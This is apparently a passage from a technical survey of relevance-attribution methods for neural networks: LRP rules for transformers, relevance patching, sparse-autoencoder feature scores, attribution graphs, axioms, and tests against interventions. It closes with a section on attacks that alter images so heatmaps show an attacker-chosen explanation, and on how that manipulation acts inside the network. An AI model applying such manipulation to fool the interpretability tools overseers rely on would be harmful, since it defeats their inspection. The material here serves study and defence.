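and CUTTIE tests the smaller groups inside C only if C has passed. With 32 channels and α = 0.05, the whole layer needs a p-value of at most 0.05 and a single channel needs 0.0016. If the assumptions of the test hold, the probability of even one false selection in the layer is at most α.

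A simulation with known answers compared CUTTIE with a simple ranking by relevance. The network used 16 of 32 channels, but only eight of these detected motifs that affected the outcome, and the other eight were shortcuts. The network gave both kinds the same weight, so the eight channels with the highest relevance included only about half of the right ones. High relevance showed that the network used a channel, but not that the channel's concept was related to the outcome. CUTTIE kept the rate of false selections near 5%, and with at least 2,000 simulated sequences it found nearly all of the right channels.

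Clever Hans strategies can still pass CUTTIE's test. The simulated shortcuts failed it because they carried no information of their own about the outcome. In a variation of the simulation, some shortcuts occurred together with real motifs that the network ignored, and these shortcuts passed in large samples. A watermark that appears mainly on photographs of cartons carries information about the class, so a watermark channel could also pass. Someone therefore still has to check what the selected channels detect.

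In the zebrafish network, CUTTIE selected 112 of 352 channels across five layers, with α set so that the probability of any false selection was at most 2.5%. Many channels in the first layer were specific to one cell type, while those in the next three layers often served several related types. The patterns the selected channels detected resembled known motifs of proteins with a role in the corresponding cells, such as GATA2 in the endoderm, the tissue that forms the gut. The error control covers only the selection of channels, not this comparison. But the network was trained without information about motifs, so the agreement is independent evidence that the selected channels represent real biological patterns.

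## Relevance of internal features in transformers

The subspace formula R_k = (U_kᵀ a)ᵀ(U_kᵀ c) works in any network for which we can compute a context vector c. Most language models are transformers, and several steps in a transformer break the LRP rules that work for convolutional networks.

A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, its residual stream. Each layer computes an update from the residual streams and adds it to them. The residual stream of one token after one layer can serve as the activation vector a.

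A layer has two blocks. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) consists of ordinary neurons and processes each token separately. The attention block carries information between tokens. It computes a score for each token that can send information by taking the dot product of that token's "key" vector and the receiving token's "query" vector. The softmax turns these scores into positive attention weights that add up to 1, and the block uses the weights to average the tokens' "value" vectors. Before each block, a normalisation step divides the residual stream by a measure of its size.

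### Products and norms

LRP-0 splits a neuron's relevance in proportion to a_j · w_jk, where w_jk is a fixed number from training. An attention block instead multiplies each value by an attention weight, which the network computes from the same text as the value. Suppose two tokens have attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and values of 8 and 4, so the output is 6 + 1 = 7. If we apply LRP-0 to the values alone, the values receive 6 and 1, and the weights receive no relevance. If we apply it to the weights too, the weights also receive 6 and 1, and the total is 14, twice the output.

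Division by a norm has the opposite effect, because relevance disappears. Put a normalisation step in front of the small network that divides both activations by their root mean square:

g = √((a₁² + a₂²) / 2)

At a = (2, 1), g is about 1.58 and the output falls from 9 to 5.69. Doubling both activations would also double g and leave the output unchanged. Because the output does not depend on the length of a, the Gradient × Input scores, 0.51 and −0.51, add up to zero. The whole 5.69 is in the constant term of the Taylor expansion, which is not assigned to any input.

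### The AttnLRP rules

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derive a rule for each of these steps from deep Taylor decomposition. (Reduan Achtibat is also the first author of the CRP paper.)

For normalisation, they expand around the zero vector, so relevance passes through the division unchanged. This is the same as treating g as a constant, which Ali and colleagues had proposed in 2022 as part of the CP-LRP method. In the example, c becomes (4, 1)/1.58 = (2.53, 0.63), and the relevances of 5.06 and 0.63 again add up to 5.69.

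For a product of two quantities, AttnLRP gives each factor half of the relevance. The Shapley value leads to the same answer. If either factor is zero, the product is zero, so whichever factor arrives last gets all the credit, and averaging over both orders gives each a half. For the attention weight A_ji that token j places on token i, the rule is

R(A_ji) = Σ_p A_ji · V_ip · R_jp / (2 O_jp + ε)

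where V_ip is entry p of the value vector of token i, and O_jp and R_jp are entry p of the block's output at token j and its relevance. In the example, both the weights and the values receive 3 and 0.5, for a total of 7.

The softmax rule has to pass the relevance of the attention weights on to the scores x_i behind them. With s_i for the attention weights and R_j for their relevance, it is

R(x_i) = x_i · (R_i − s_i · Σ_j R_j)

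The subtraction is there because the weights always add up to 1, so raising one token's score lowers the weights of all the others. For instance, scores of 1.10 and 0 give weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The first score then receives a relevance of 1.10 · (3 − 0.75 · 3.5) = 0.41, and the second receives 0.

Of the weights' 3.5 in relevance, only 0.41 reaches the scores, and a bias term absorbs the rest. Achtibat and colleagues accept this loss because the softmax gives each of N tokens a weight of 1/N even when all scores are zero, so the scores did not cause all of the weight. Earlier methods assigned all the relevance to the scores. A score of zero then received relevance, and the next step of the backward pass divided that relevance by a number close to zero. In one question-answering example, the relevances from these methods reached about 10¹⁵ in size, while those from AttnLRP stayed between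 −4 and 4.

Despite its derivation, AttnLRP's softmax rule can give different relevances for the same attention weights. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the weights unchanged but changes the relevances from 0.41 and 0 to 2.29 and −1.88. The derivation also uses different expansion points, the zero vector for normalisation and the actual input for the softmax. Sixt and Landgraf had objected that deep Taylor decomposition leaves the choice of expansion point open, so the case for AttnLRP depends on how well it does in tests.

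The first two columns below give the area between two curves, one from removing the least relevant parts of the input first and the other from removing the most relevant first. The last two give the share of questions for which the most relevant token was inside the correct answer in the text. Higher is better in every column. Gradient × attention rollout weights each layer's attention by its gradients, then multiplies the results across all layers.

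| Method | ViT-B-16, images | LLaMa 2-7b, next word | Mixtral 8x7b, questions | Flan-T5-XL, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Gradient × attention rollout | 2.60 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| CP-LRP with the gamma rule | 6.06 | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance through the values, so comparing scores with it helps show what the softmax rule adds. The rule adds very little for the vision transformer ViT-B-16, where the gamma rule in the linear layers raised the score from 2.53 to 6.06 and also passing relevance through the softmax added only 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax in vision transformers when speed matters. The gain is clearer for LLaMa 2 and largest for Mixtral. Mixtral sends each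 token through a selection of several MLPs, and Achtibat and colleagues attribute the gap to the softmax and the multiplications in these parts, so attention is probably not the main reason for it.

CP-LRP may also have had gaps elsewhere. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations did not redistribute relevance through the activation functions of the MLP blocks. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness in the question-answering columns, which are based on the assumption that the model uses only the answer, although it must also use the surrounding text to find the answer.

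### From the rules to a context vector

All of these rules multiply an activation by a factor from the layers above. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) accordingly writes LRP for transformers as

R(x) = x ⊙ ∇̃z

where z is the output being explained, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ∇̃ is a gradient with altered rules at certain steps. This altered gradient is the context vector. To compute it, a programmer marks quantities such as g as constants and runs the usual gradient calculation.

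The backward pass thus yields relevances for neurons in every layer. Achtibat and colleagues used them to study Phi-1.5, a small language model. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", which the model completed with "Arctic", one of the most relevant neurons was number 3948 in layer 17. The sentences that activated it most were about cold temperatures, and its output weights favoured words such as "freezing" and "Arctic". When they switched this neuron off and strongly amplified another that stood for sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. Because they changed both neurons at once, and the amplified one may well have caused most of the effect, the new answer does not show how much the "Arctic" prediction depended on neuron 3948.

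### Rules for basic operations

AttnLRP's software needs a modified copy of each model type, in which the attention, linear, normalisation and activation layers call the LRP rules. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, avoid this by writing rules for basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Their method, DynamicLRP, follows the computation graph, the record of operations that deep-learning software keeps to calculate gradients. A new architecture built from the same operations needs no new rules.

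The graph often lacks values that LRP needs. For c = a + b, both slopes are 1 whatever a and b are, so the software does not store a and b. LRP needs them, however, to divide the relevance of c. DynamicLRP creates a placeholder, called a promise, and continues down the graph until it reaches an operation that stored the missing values or data it can use to recompute them. It then calculates the postponed relevance and passes it down the path it has already searched.

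With rules for 47 types of operation, DynamicLRP covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for images, text and audio. Of the 25 it missed, 24 were a variant of a single splitting operation in one model. Coverage only means that a rule exists, and the resulting scores may still describe the model poorly. On ViT-B-16, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 for the area between removal curves, far better than Integrated Gradients at 0.10. DynamicLRP was faster than AttnLRP, at 9.7 images per second compared with 6.0, but used more memory. Lee and Millan Arias skipped the softmax in this test, so it does not check the softmax rule. On VGG16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77, slightly above the 1.69 of an existing LRP library.

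A choice of rule hides even in simple addition. Lee and Millan Arias suggest splitting the relevance of a sum by absolute size:

R_a = R_c · |a| / (|a| + |b|)

Every block in a transformer adds its result to the residual stream, so this rule would apply twice in each layer. If the residual stream holds 4 and a block adds −1, the rule divides a relevance of 3 into 2.4 and 0.6, whereas LRP-0 would give 4 and −1. Bach and colleagues had used this kind of rule as their example of a misleading one. Anyone who wants to know whether a block supported or opposed a prediction should therefore check how the software treats addition.

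### Relevance patching

Researchers who study language models often use activation patching to find the components responsible for a behaviour. They run the model on two prompts, copy the activations of one component from the second run into the first, and record how much the output changes. This takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates the changes for all components from one backward pass by multiplying the difference in activations by the gradient of the output.

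Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with the factor by which LRP multiplies an activation. They call it the propagation coefficient, and it is the same quantity as c:

estimated change = (a_patch − a_original) · c

If a_patch is zero, the estimate is −a · c, the component's total relevance with the sign reversed. Relevance patching (RelP) therefore generalises relevance from a comparison with zero to a comparison with another prompt.

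In a plain ReLU network, LRP-0 makes c equal to the gradient, so RelP and attribution patching give the same estimates. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used LRP-0 in the linear layers of their transformers. Their method therefore differs from attribution patching only where it treats something as constant, namely in normalisation steps, activation functions and gates that multiply two signals. The small network with normalisation, whose original activations are (2, 1), illustrates the difference.

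| Patch | Actual change in output | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | −1.90 | −0.76 | −1.90 |
| (4, 2) | 0 | 0 | 5.69 |

The vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2) have the same length, so g stays constant and RelP is exact. The gradient is accurate only for small changes and underestimates this one. For (4, 2), RelP predicts that the output will double, because it holds g constant although g also doubles. RelP should therefore work well if a patch changes the direction of the residual stream more than its length, which is plausible for two nearly identical prompts.

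The main test used prompts such as "Then, John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Each prompt was paired with a second one in which the two names swapped places. For 100 pairs and eight models, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues correlated the estimates from attribution patching and RelP with the results of activation patching. The table shows the correlations for four of the models, with attribution patching first and RelP second.

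| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across the eight models, with the attention outputs of GPT-2 small as the only exception. The gains were usually small for attention outputs. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used no special rule for attention, so they did not test whether AttnLRP's softmax rule would improve the estimates further.

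Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models, had the lowest RelP correlations in all three columns. One model is not enough to show that size is the cause, but it is still unclear how well RelP works on larger models. All the prompts came from three sentence templates for a single task. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the estimates have the right scale, so RelP could predict changes twice as large as the real ones and still have a correlation of 1.

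### Scoring the features of a sparse autoencoder

A language model probably represents many more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions, so they cannot all have perpendicular directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate small network that learns a large set of directions for one layer of a finished model. As *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) sets out, an encoder computes an amount z_i for each direction, and a decoder rebuilds the activation vector from these amounts. Researchers call the directions features or latents. Training minimises

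‖a − â‖² + α · Σ_i |z_i|

where â is the rebuilt vector, as in the version that *Follow the Features* (2026) gives. The second term pushes most of the amounts to zero, and a larger α leaves fewer features active. In the experiments of *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the SAEs for the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B had 425,984 features in total, of which roughly 100 per layer were active at any one token.

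The rebuilt vector is never quite right, so the full activation vector is

a = Σ_i z_i d_i + b + e

where d_i is the decoder direction of feature i, b is a fixed bias vector and e is the error. The relevance of the layer is a · c. Taking the dot product of every term with c gives

a · c = Σ_i z_i (d_i · c) + b · c + e · c

The relevance of feature i is therefore R_i = z_i (d_i · c), the feature's activation times the output's response to the feature's decoder direction. The relevance of the bias is b · c, and that of the error is e · c. R_i has the same form as the earlier score for non-perpendicular directions, with the encoder as the filter and the decoder direction as the pattern.

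Suppose an SAE for the small network has the decoder directions (1, 0) for stripes, (1, 1) for light, and (0, 1). There are two ways to write a = (2, 1) exactly with two of them. One unit each of stripes and light gives relevances of 4 and 5, while two units of (1, 0) and one of (0, 1) give 8 and 1. The training penalty favours stripes and light, because their amounts add up to 2 instead of 3. It also pulls the amounts down a little, for example from 1 to 0.9:

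| Part | Vector | Relevance with c = (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 units of stripes | (0.9, 0) | 3.6 |
| 0.9 units of light | (0.9, 0.9) | 4.5 |
| Error | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.9 |
| Total | (2, 1) | 9 |

The penalty produced the split of 4 and 5 rather than 8 and 1, and it does not take into account how the network uses these directions. Another SAE for the same layer could divide the same relevance among other features.

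A short error vector can still have a large error relevance. Training keeps e short, but e · c also depends on the direction of e. The errors (0.2, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0.2) are equally long, but their relevances are 0.9 and −0.2. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed the error terms of the residual stream from Pythia-70M, the model's performance dropped severely, so the features alone had missed something that affected performance. Removing the error terms of the attention and MLP blocks reduced performance less.

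In that experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied LRP directly to SAE features. The model had to match a verb to its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They scored every feature with RelP, kept those above a threshold, and replaced the activations of all others with their averages. Keeping about 100 features preserved most of the model's performance, while preserving half of it took around 1,500 neurons. RelP selected features about as well as Integrated Gradients with ten steps, but needed only one backward pass.

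A method that scores features by comparing two prompts gives zero to any feature with the same activation in both, even if that feature is necessary in both and its relevance z_i (d_i · c) is high. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, only 10,700 to 31,100 of Gemma's 425,984 features received a nonzero score on a given example, because only these differed in activation between the two prompts.

The factor d_i · c is reliable only near the actual input. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) used the ordinary gradient as c and compared d_i · c with the effect of pushing activations along a feature's direction. The two agreed closely for small pushes. When the push was as large as the feature's highest recorded activation, d_i · c still had the right sign for nearly all the features tested. At five times that size, the prediction was usually off by more than half.

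SAE training, like the DSA baseline for DRSA, finds structure using only the activations, and we use c only to score the result. PRCA and DRSA also use c to find the directions. They need pairs of activation and context vectors, which the rules for transformers can provide for tokens as the older rules did for image positions. For one task, they would give a few subspaces that together cover the whole layer, so no relevance would go to an error term. But the subspaces would have to be perpendicular, and someone would still have to interpret each one.

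### Attribution graphs

The score z_i (d_i · c) measures how much a feature contributed to the output, but not which later features it acted through. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) draw the connections between features as a graph for one prompt at a time. Their features come from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input, so they can replace the block. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

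When transcoders replaced all the MLP blocks in an 18-layer model, it predicted the same next token as before on only half of a varied set of prompts. To explain the model's output on a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the transcoders' errors back in and fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The outputs then match the original model's exactly, and the path from one feature to the next is linear.

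An arrow in the graph from feature s to a later feature t has the weight

A_st = z_s · (d_s · c_t)

The weight of an arrow into feature t is given by the relevance formula for SAE features, with t in place of the logit. The vector c_t starts as the encoder direction of t and passes backward through the fixed attention weights and normalisation factors. A cross-layer feature has a decoder direction for each layer it contributes to, and the weight sums the products for all of these directions. The weights of the arrows into a feature add up to its pre-activation, apart from any bias terms, so conservation holds for each feature.

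The three approaches treat the difficult steps differently:

| Step | AttnLRP | RelP experiments | Attribution graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Receive half of the relevance, which continues through the softmax | Ordinary gradient | Fixed |
| Normalisation factor | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| MLP block | LRP rules | LRP rules | Transcoder features take its place |

Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs by switching features off in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph, counting indirect paths, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They also compared the effects of the same changes in the original model and its linear stand-in. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew from layer to layer, particularly in the size of the effects. They suspect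 that the fixed normalisation factors are the cause. The patch (4, 2) in the small network shows the same kind of error, since the estimate grows with the activations but the real output does not.

Error terms have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so the graph cannot trace an influence back past them. When the model refused a request in scrambled spelling to write malware, nearly all of the graph at the scrambled words consisted of error terms, and it could not show what had led to the refusal. The graph also omits features with an activation of zero. In one case, the model answered a question because features for a familiar name had switched off a "can't answer" feature. With z_s = 0, this feature has no relevance under any of the formulas here, just as h₁ has none at a = (1, 3), although its inactivity made the answer possible.

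Fixing the attention weights also means that the graph doesn't show why the model attended to a word. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally", and the graph has arrows from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction. Smaller models attend to the earlier "Sally" because it also follows "Aunt", but the graph leaves this out. AttnLRP could assign some relevance to the two occurrences of "Aunt", because it passes relevance on to queries and keys. But a separate score for each token would not show that the match between them mattered.

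A match is a property of a pair. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, and if we write the residual streams of both tokens as sums of features, it becomes

score = Σ_i Σ_j z_i z′_j (d_iᵀ W d_j) + terms with biases and errors

where z_i and z′_j are the feature activations at the receiving and the sending token, and W combines the query and key weights. Each term belongs to one pair of features, such as "this word is Aunt" and "the previous word was Aunt". With 100 active features on each side, a single score has 10,000 such terms. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention patterns through interactions between features in this way and add the results to attribution graphs.

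## Testing relevance scores against interventions

Ameisen and colleagues tested their attribution graphs by switching features off in the original model. The same test works for any relevance score. We remove a neuron or a direction from the activation vector, run the rest of the network, and compare the fall in the output with the score. In the small network at a = (2, 1), where the output is 9, the results are:

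| Part removed | Remaining activations | New output | Fall in output | Relevance under LRP-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (0, 1) | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Second neuron | (2, 0) | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0.5, −0.5) | 1.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Direction (1, −1)/√2 | (1.5, 1.5) | 7.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Three of the four scores match exactly. The first neuron's relevance is too high by 1.

### When relevance predicts removal

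The error comes from h₁. As a₁ shrinks from 2, the output falls by 4 per unit until a₁ reaches 0.5. At that point 2a₁ − a₂ reaches zero, so h₁ switches off and the output falls by only 2 per unit after that. The total fall is 1.5 · 4 + 0.5 · 2 = 7, but the relevance score is calculated using the first slope for the whole distance.

In general, if v is the part of a that we remove, the output falls by

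f(a) − f(a − v) = v · ∫₀¹ ∇f(a − tv) dt

With the gradient as context vector, the relevance of v is v · ∇f(a). This equals the drop in output from removing v, f(a) − f(a − v), if the slope along v stays the same from a to a − v. In a ReLU network, this holds if no neuron switches on or off in between. When we remove the sum direction, h₂ reaches zero only at the end, so the match is exact. Other rules don't guarantee a match under this condition. For example, the gamma rule with γ = 1 gives the sum direction a relevance of 7.93, which differs from the drop in output even though no neuron switches before the end.

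Better rules could not eliminate every error, because the effects of removing neurons need not add up to the output. Removing each of the two neurons separately lowers the output by amounts that sum to 8, but the output is 9. Scores that obey conservation must sum to 9, so at least one of them must differ from the effect of removing its neuron. Scores can both divide up the output and predict the effects of removal only where the network is close to linear.

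The gap can be much larger than 1 in 9. Suppose a network computes the larger of two non-negative activations, as ReLU(a₁ − a₂) + ReLU(a₂). At (2, 1.9), LRP-0 assigns a₁ the entire output of 2, but removing a₁ lowers the output by only 0.1, to the value of a₂. If the network instead computes the smaller activation, as ReLU(a₁) − ReLU(a₁ − a₂), the output at (2, 1) is 1. LRP-0 assigns a₁ no relevance, but removing a₁ reduces the output to 0. Relevance can thus overrate evidence that other evidence can replace and underrate evidence that works only in combination.

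The measured effect also depends on what replaces the missing part. Sarpong and Commey distinguish several conventions, which give different results for the first neuron. Replacing a₁ with zero lowers the output by 7. If a₁ averages 1 over the dataset, replacing it with that average lowers the output by 4. Another convention averages the output over all inputs with the same a₂. If a₁ is always twice a₂ in the data, then a₂ = 1 implies a₁ = 2, and the output doesn't fall. Relevance with a zero reference can at best predict the effect of setting a₁ to zero. Relevance patching extends this prediction to other fixed replacements.

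Removal is an imperfect test because it can create activations that the network could not produce. Removing the sum direction lowers the output by 7.5, which exactly matches the relevance score, but it leaves the activations (0.5, −0.5), and no ReLU layer can produce a negative value. If we set the negative entry to zero, the output is 2 and the fall is 7. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) cautions that a model might not be reliable on modified samples. Blanking out patches of an image can cause the same problem by giving a classifier an input unlike those it was trained on.

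Even an accurate removal test describes only the network. Sarpong and Commey distinguish attribution from a feature's causal effect, which is how the prediction would change if somebody intervened on that feature. Deleting the direction for stripes shows what the upper layers do without it, but photographing a horse instead of a zebra would change many other activations too.

### Rules that lose the upper layers

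*When Explanations Lie*, the earlier work by Sixt and others, found heatmaps that did not change with the last layer's parameters. It attributes this to backward passes that replace the gradient with a modified rule. Methods that use the true gradient, or that only query the model from outside, do not have this problem, though they may have others.

The paper's cosine similarity convergence (CSC) metric measures how far the loss has progressed. We can compute a version of it on the small network. At the hidden layer, the class with logit y = h₁ + 2h₂ has the context vector (1, 2), and the second class, y₂ = 3h₁, has (3, 0). The cosine of the angle between them is 0.45. To imitate a deep network, we now pass both vectors backward through the same hidden layer several times.

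| Backward steps | Positive contributions only | Gamma rule, γ = 1 | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

Under the positive rule, the context vectors for the two classes end up pointing the same way. Under the gamma rule and the gradient, the negative weight from a₂ to h₁ prevents this by repeatedly turning the vectors. Real layers have different weights at every step, so the figures for these two rules would not repeat so regularly, but the positive rule still could not turn the vectors apart again.

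According to *When Explanations Lie*, several groups had already noticed that some of these heatmaps barely depend on the class and had proposed ways to make them more class-sensitive. The usual remedy is to use different rules at different depths. The position of the concept layer then matters, because the rules above it determine the scores R_k, while those below it affect only the concept heatmaps.

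Chormai and colleagues avoided the gamma rule above their VGG16 subspaces, so this objection does not apply to their R_k for that model, but their heatmaps are more vulnerable to it. If a network used the positive rule in every lower layer, two concepts at the same position would produce nearly the same fine pattern of pixels. The heatmaps could still differ in which positions they highlight, but a reader could learn little about the concept from the detail inside each region.

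### Heatmaps that survive random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues introduced a test that replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and checks whether the heatmap changes. If the heatmap explains the trained model, it should change. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) reports that modified backward passes often produce nearly identical heatmaps even when the random weights drastically alter the decision.

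Binder and colleagues replied in 2023 that the test is a poor way to rank methods. They argued that a heatmap of unrelated noise passes easily because it changes every time. They also argued that the usual procedure, which randomises a network from the top down, leaves the activations below the random layers unchanged, so neurons with large activations will probably still contribute strongly to whatever the random layers compute.

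This second point applies to R_j = a_j · c_j, where only c_j changes. Suppose one neuron is ten times as active as another, and we draw both context values independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. The more active neuron still has the larger relevance in absolute value in about 94% of cases, but its relevance is as likely to be negative as positive. The explanation will therefore look almost unchanged if we compare only absolute values, even though the signed scores will often be reversed.

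Concept scores have the same structure, (u · a)(u · c), so both the objection and the reply apply to them too. A strongly expressed direction can rank near the top even if c is meaningless. Comparing the context vectors themselves before and after randomisation is more informative, as is measuring what c adds to the result. Comparing DRSA with DSA measures this contribution, which was about a third of DRSA's advantage over random subspaces on one VGG16 model.

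Binder's argument does not justify the positive rule, whose context vector would hardly change even if the random weights reversed the meaning of every class. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* defends these heatmaps differently, as showing the input information that the decision used rather than scoring the inputs. That interpretation may justify the heatmaps, but it would not justify adding scores up by concept or subtracting a score from a logit, since both operations are meaningful only if the scores measure amounts.

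### The Taylor argument and the choice of rule

Sixt and Landgraf object that deep Taylor decomposition restricts the root points too little to justify any particular rule. For example, every point with a₂ = 2a₁ is a root of the neuron h₁, including (2, 4), which a ReLU layer could produce. This root differs from a = (2, 1) only in a₂, so the expansion assigns all of h₁'s relevance of 3 to a₂, even though a₂ suppresses h₁. Adding the usual 4 and 2 from h₂ gives final scores of (4, 5), which are positive and sum to 9.

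Removing the neurons or directions one at a time shows that these scores are inaccurate. Removing one neuron lowers the output by 7, and removing the other lowers it by 1. Removing the sum and difference directions lowers it by 7.5 and 1.5, respectively. The table gives the total error for the two neurons and for the two directions.

| Rule | Neuron scores | Total error | Direction scores | Total error |
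|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 8 and 1 | 1 | 7.5 and 1.5 | 0 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 7.43 and 1.57 | 1 | 7.93 and 1.07 | 0.86 |
| Positive contributions only | 7 and 2 | 1 | 8.25 and 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Root (2, 4) for h₁ | 4 and 5 | 7 | 10.5 and −1.5 | 6 |

The first three rules tie on the neurons, because conservation forces an error of at least 1 for each rule. LRP-0 does best on the directions, but this network is nearly linear around the input, which suits a gradient-based method.

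Gradient × Input does less well on deep networks. In patch-flipping on 5,000 images, where lower is better, Chormai and colleagues measured 5.78 for LRP, 7.08 for Gradient × Input and 8.32 for a random order on VGG16. On NFNet-F0 the figures were 3.64, 5.16 and 5.42. These results are a reason to use the gamma rule whether or not the Taylor argument holds. Chormai and colleagues also considered how noisy the heatmaps looked. On NFNet-F0 they chose γ = 0.1 even though γ = 0.01 scored slightly better (3.54 compared with 3.64), because the heatmaps for γ = 0.01 looked noisier.

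The Taylor critique applies to concept scores only through the context vector c. However, these patch-flipping results concern pixel rankings, so they support a rule's heatmaps more directly than its concept scores R_k.

### Formal properties

Some objections concern rules that an attribution method ought to obey for every model and input, which Sarpong and Commey call axioms. Besides completeness, their list includes implementation invariance, which requires that two networks computing the same function receive the same scores.

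LRP can violate this axiom. For non-negative inputs, the network ReLU(a₁ + a₂) − ReLU(a₂) returns a₁. At (2, 1), LRP-0 gives the scores (2, 0), the same as for a network that passes a₁ through directly. The gamma rule with γ = 1 gives (1.6, 0.4). The score for a₂ is not zero, although a₂ has no effect on the output, because the rule gives less weight to the second neuron, which cancels a₂'s contribution through the first. This also violates a second axiom, "dummy", which requires a score of zero for inputs that have no effect.

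| Property | Requirement | LRP-0 in a ReLU network without biases | Gamma rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Scores add up to the change from the reference output | Keeps | Keeps, without biases |
| Implementation invariance | Equal functions get equal scores | Keeps | Breaks |
| Dummy | An input without effect gets zero | Keeps | Breaks |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable inputs with equal values get equal scores | Keeps | Breaks |
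| Sensitivity | An input that changes the prediction gets a nonzero score | Breaks | Breaks |

LRP-0 satisfies the first four properties because it coincides with Gradient × Input in such networks. Sarpong and Commey claim the same equivalence for the epsilon rule, but it holds only as ε approaches zero. With ε = 1, the small network's scores were (5.4, 0.675), which violate completeness. The gamma rule violates symmetry. The network ReLU(a₁ + 2a₂) − ReLU(a₂) computes a₁ + a₂, yet at (1, 1) the rule gives the inputs scores of 0.8 and 1.2.

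Sensitivity fails because inactive neurons pass no relevance back. In ReLU(a₂ − a₁) + a₂ at a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 1, a₁ connects to the output only through a neuron that is off. All the LRP rules for hidden layers therefore give a₁ zero relevance, although removing it would raise the output from 1 to 2. This matters as much for concepts as for pixels, because a concept whose only effect is to keep another neuron off gets no relevance.

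Implementation invariance is hardly a sensible requirement for concept scores. Two networks can compute the same function with different hidden layers, and a concept score is supposed to describe the hidden layer. It is still a fair requirement for pixel heatmaps that are meant to explain the function.

No method could pass every test of this kind. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no feature-attribution method can satisfy every one of a small set of reasonable requirements. They conclude that choosing a method means choosing which requirements to keep, and they want studies to report that choice.

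### Manipulated explanations

The tests so far assume that nobody has tampered with the input. An attacker can alter an image so slightly that it looks the same and the model returns almost the same output, but the heatmap changes into one the attacker has chosen.

Sharp bends in the function can make relevance scores jump. Near (1, 2), the small network's output hardly changes when h₁ switches off, but its LRP-0 scores jump from about (4, 2) to (2, 4). Earlier work that Chormai and colleagues build on found that curvature limits how far an explanation can move, and that replacing each ReLU with softplus, a version whose slope changes gradually, makes explanations harder to manipulate.

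Chormai and colleagues used PRCA to study where in the network the manipulation acts. The average relevance of a direction u over a dataset is uᵀ E[a cᵀ] u, where E stands for the average. PRCA's first component is the direction that maximises it, which is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue of

E[a cᵀ + c aᵀ]

They computed it for the class "tibetan terrier" from 500 training images, at the end of VGG16's fourth convolutional block. They then altered 50 validation images of the class. For each image x, an optimiser searched for an altered image x′ that minimises

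‖H(x′) − H_target‖² + λ ‖p(x′) − p(x)‖²

Here H is the LRP heatmap, p is the vector of class probabilities, and λ sets how strictly the probabilities must stay the same. H_target is the heatmap of a random image from another class, rescaled to match the original's total relevance.

The attack made the heatmaps of the altered images closer, on average, to the planted target than to the original heatmap, as measured by mean squared error. Chormai and colleagues then split each manipulated heatmap into the part that passes through the first PRCA component and the rest. The part through the first component was closer to the original heatmap than to the target.

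In the remainder, the positive relevance resembled the planted heatmap, and the negative relevance resembled part of the original with its sign reversed. The manipulation therefore left much of the original evidence in place and cancelled it elsewhere in the layer. For example, if the original heatmap is (4, 0) and the planted one is (0, 4), the first component might still carry (4, 0) while the remainder carries (−4, 4), and the two add up to (0, 4).

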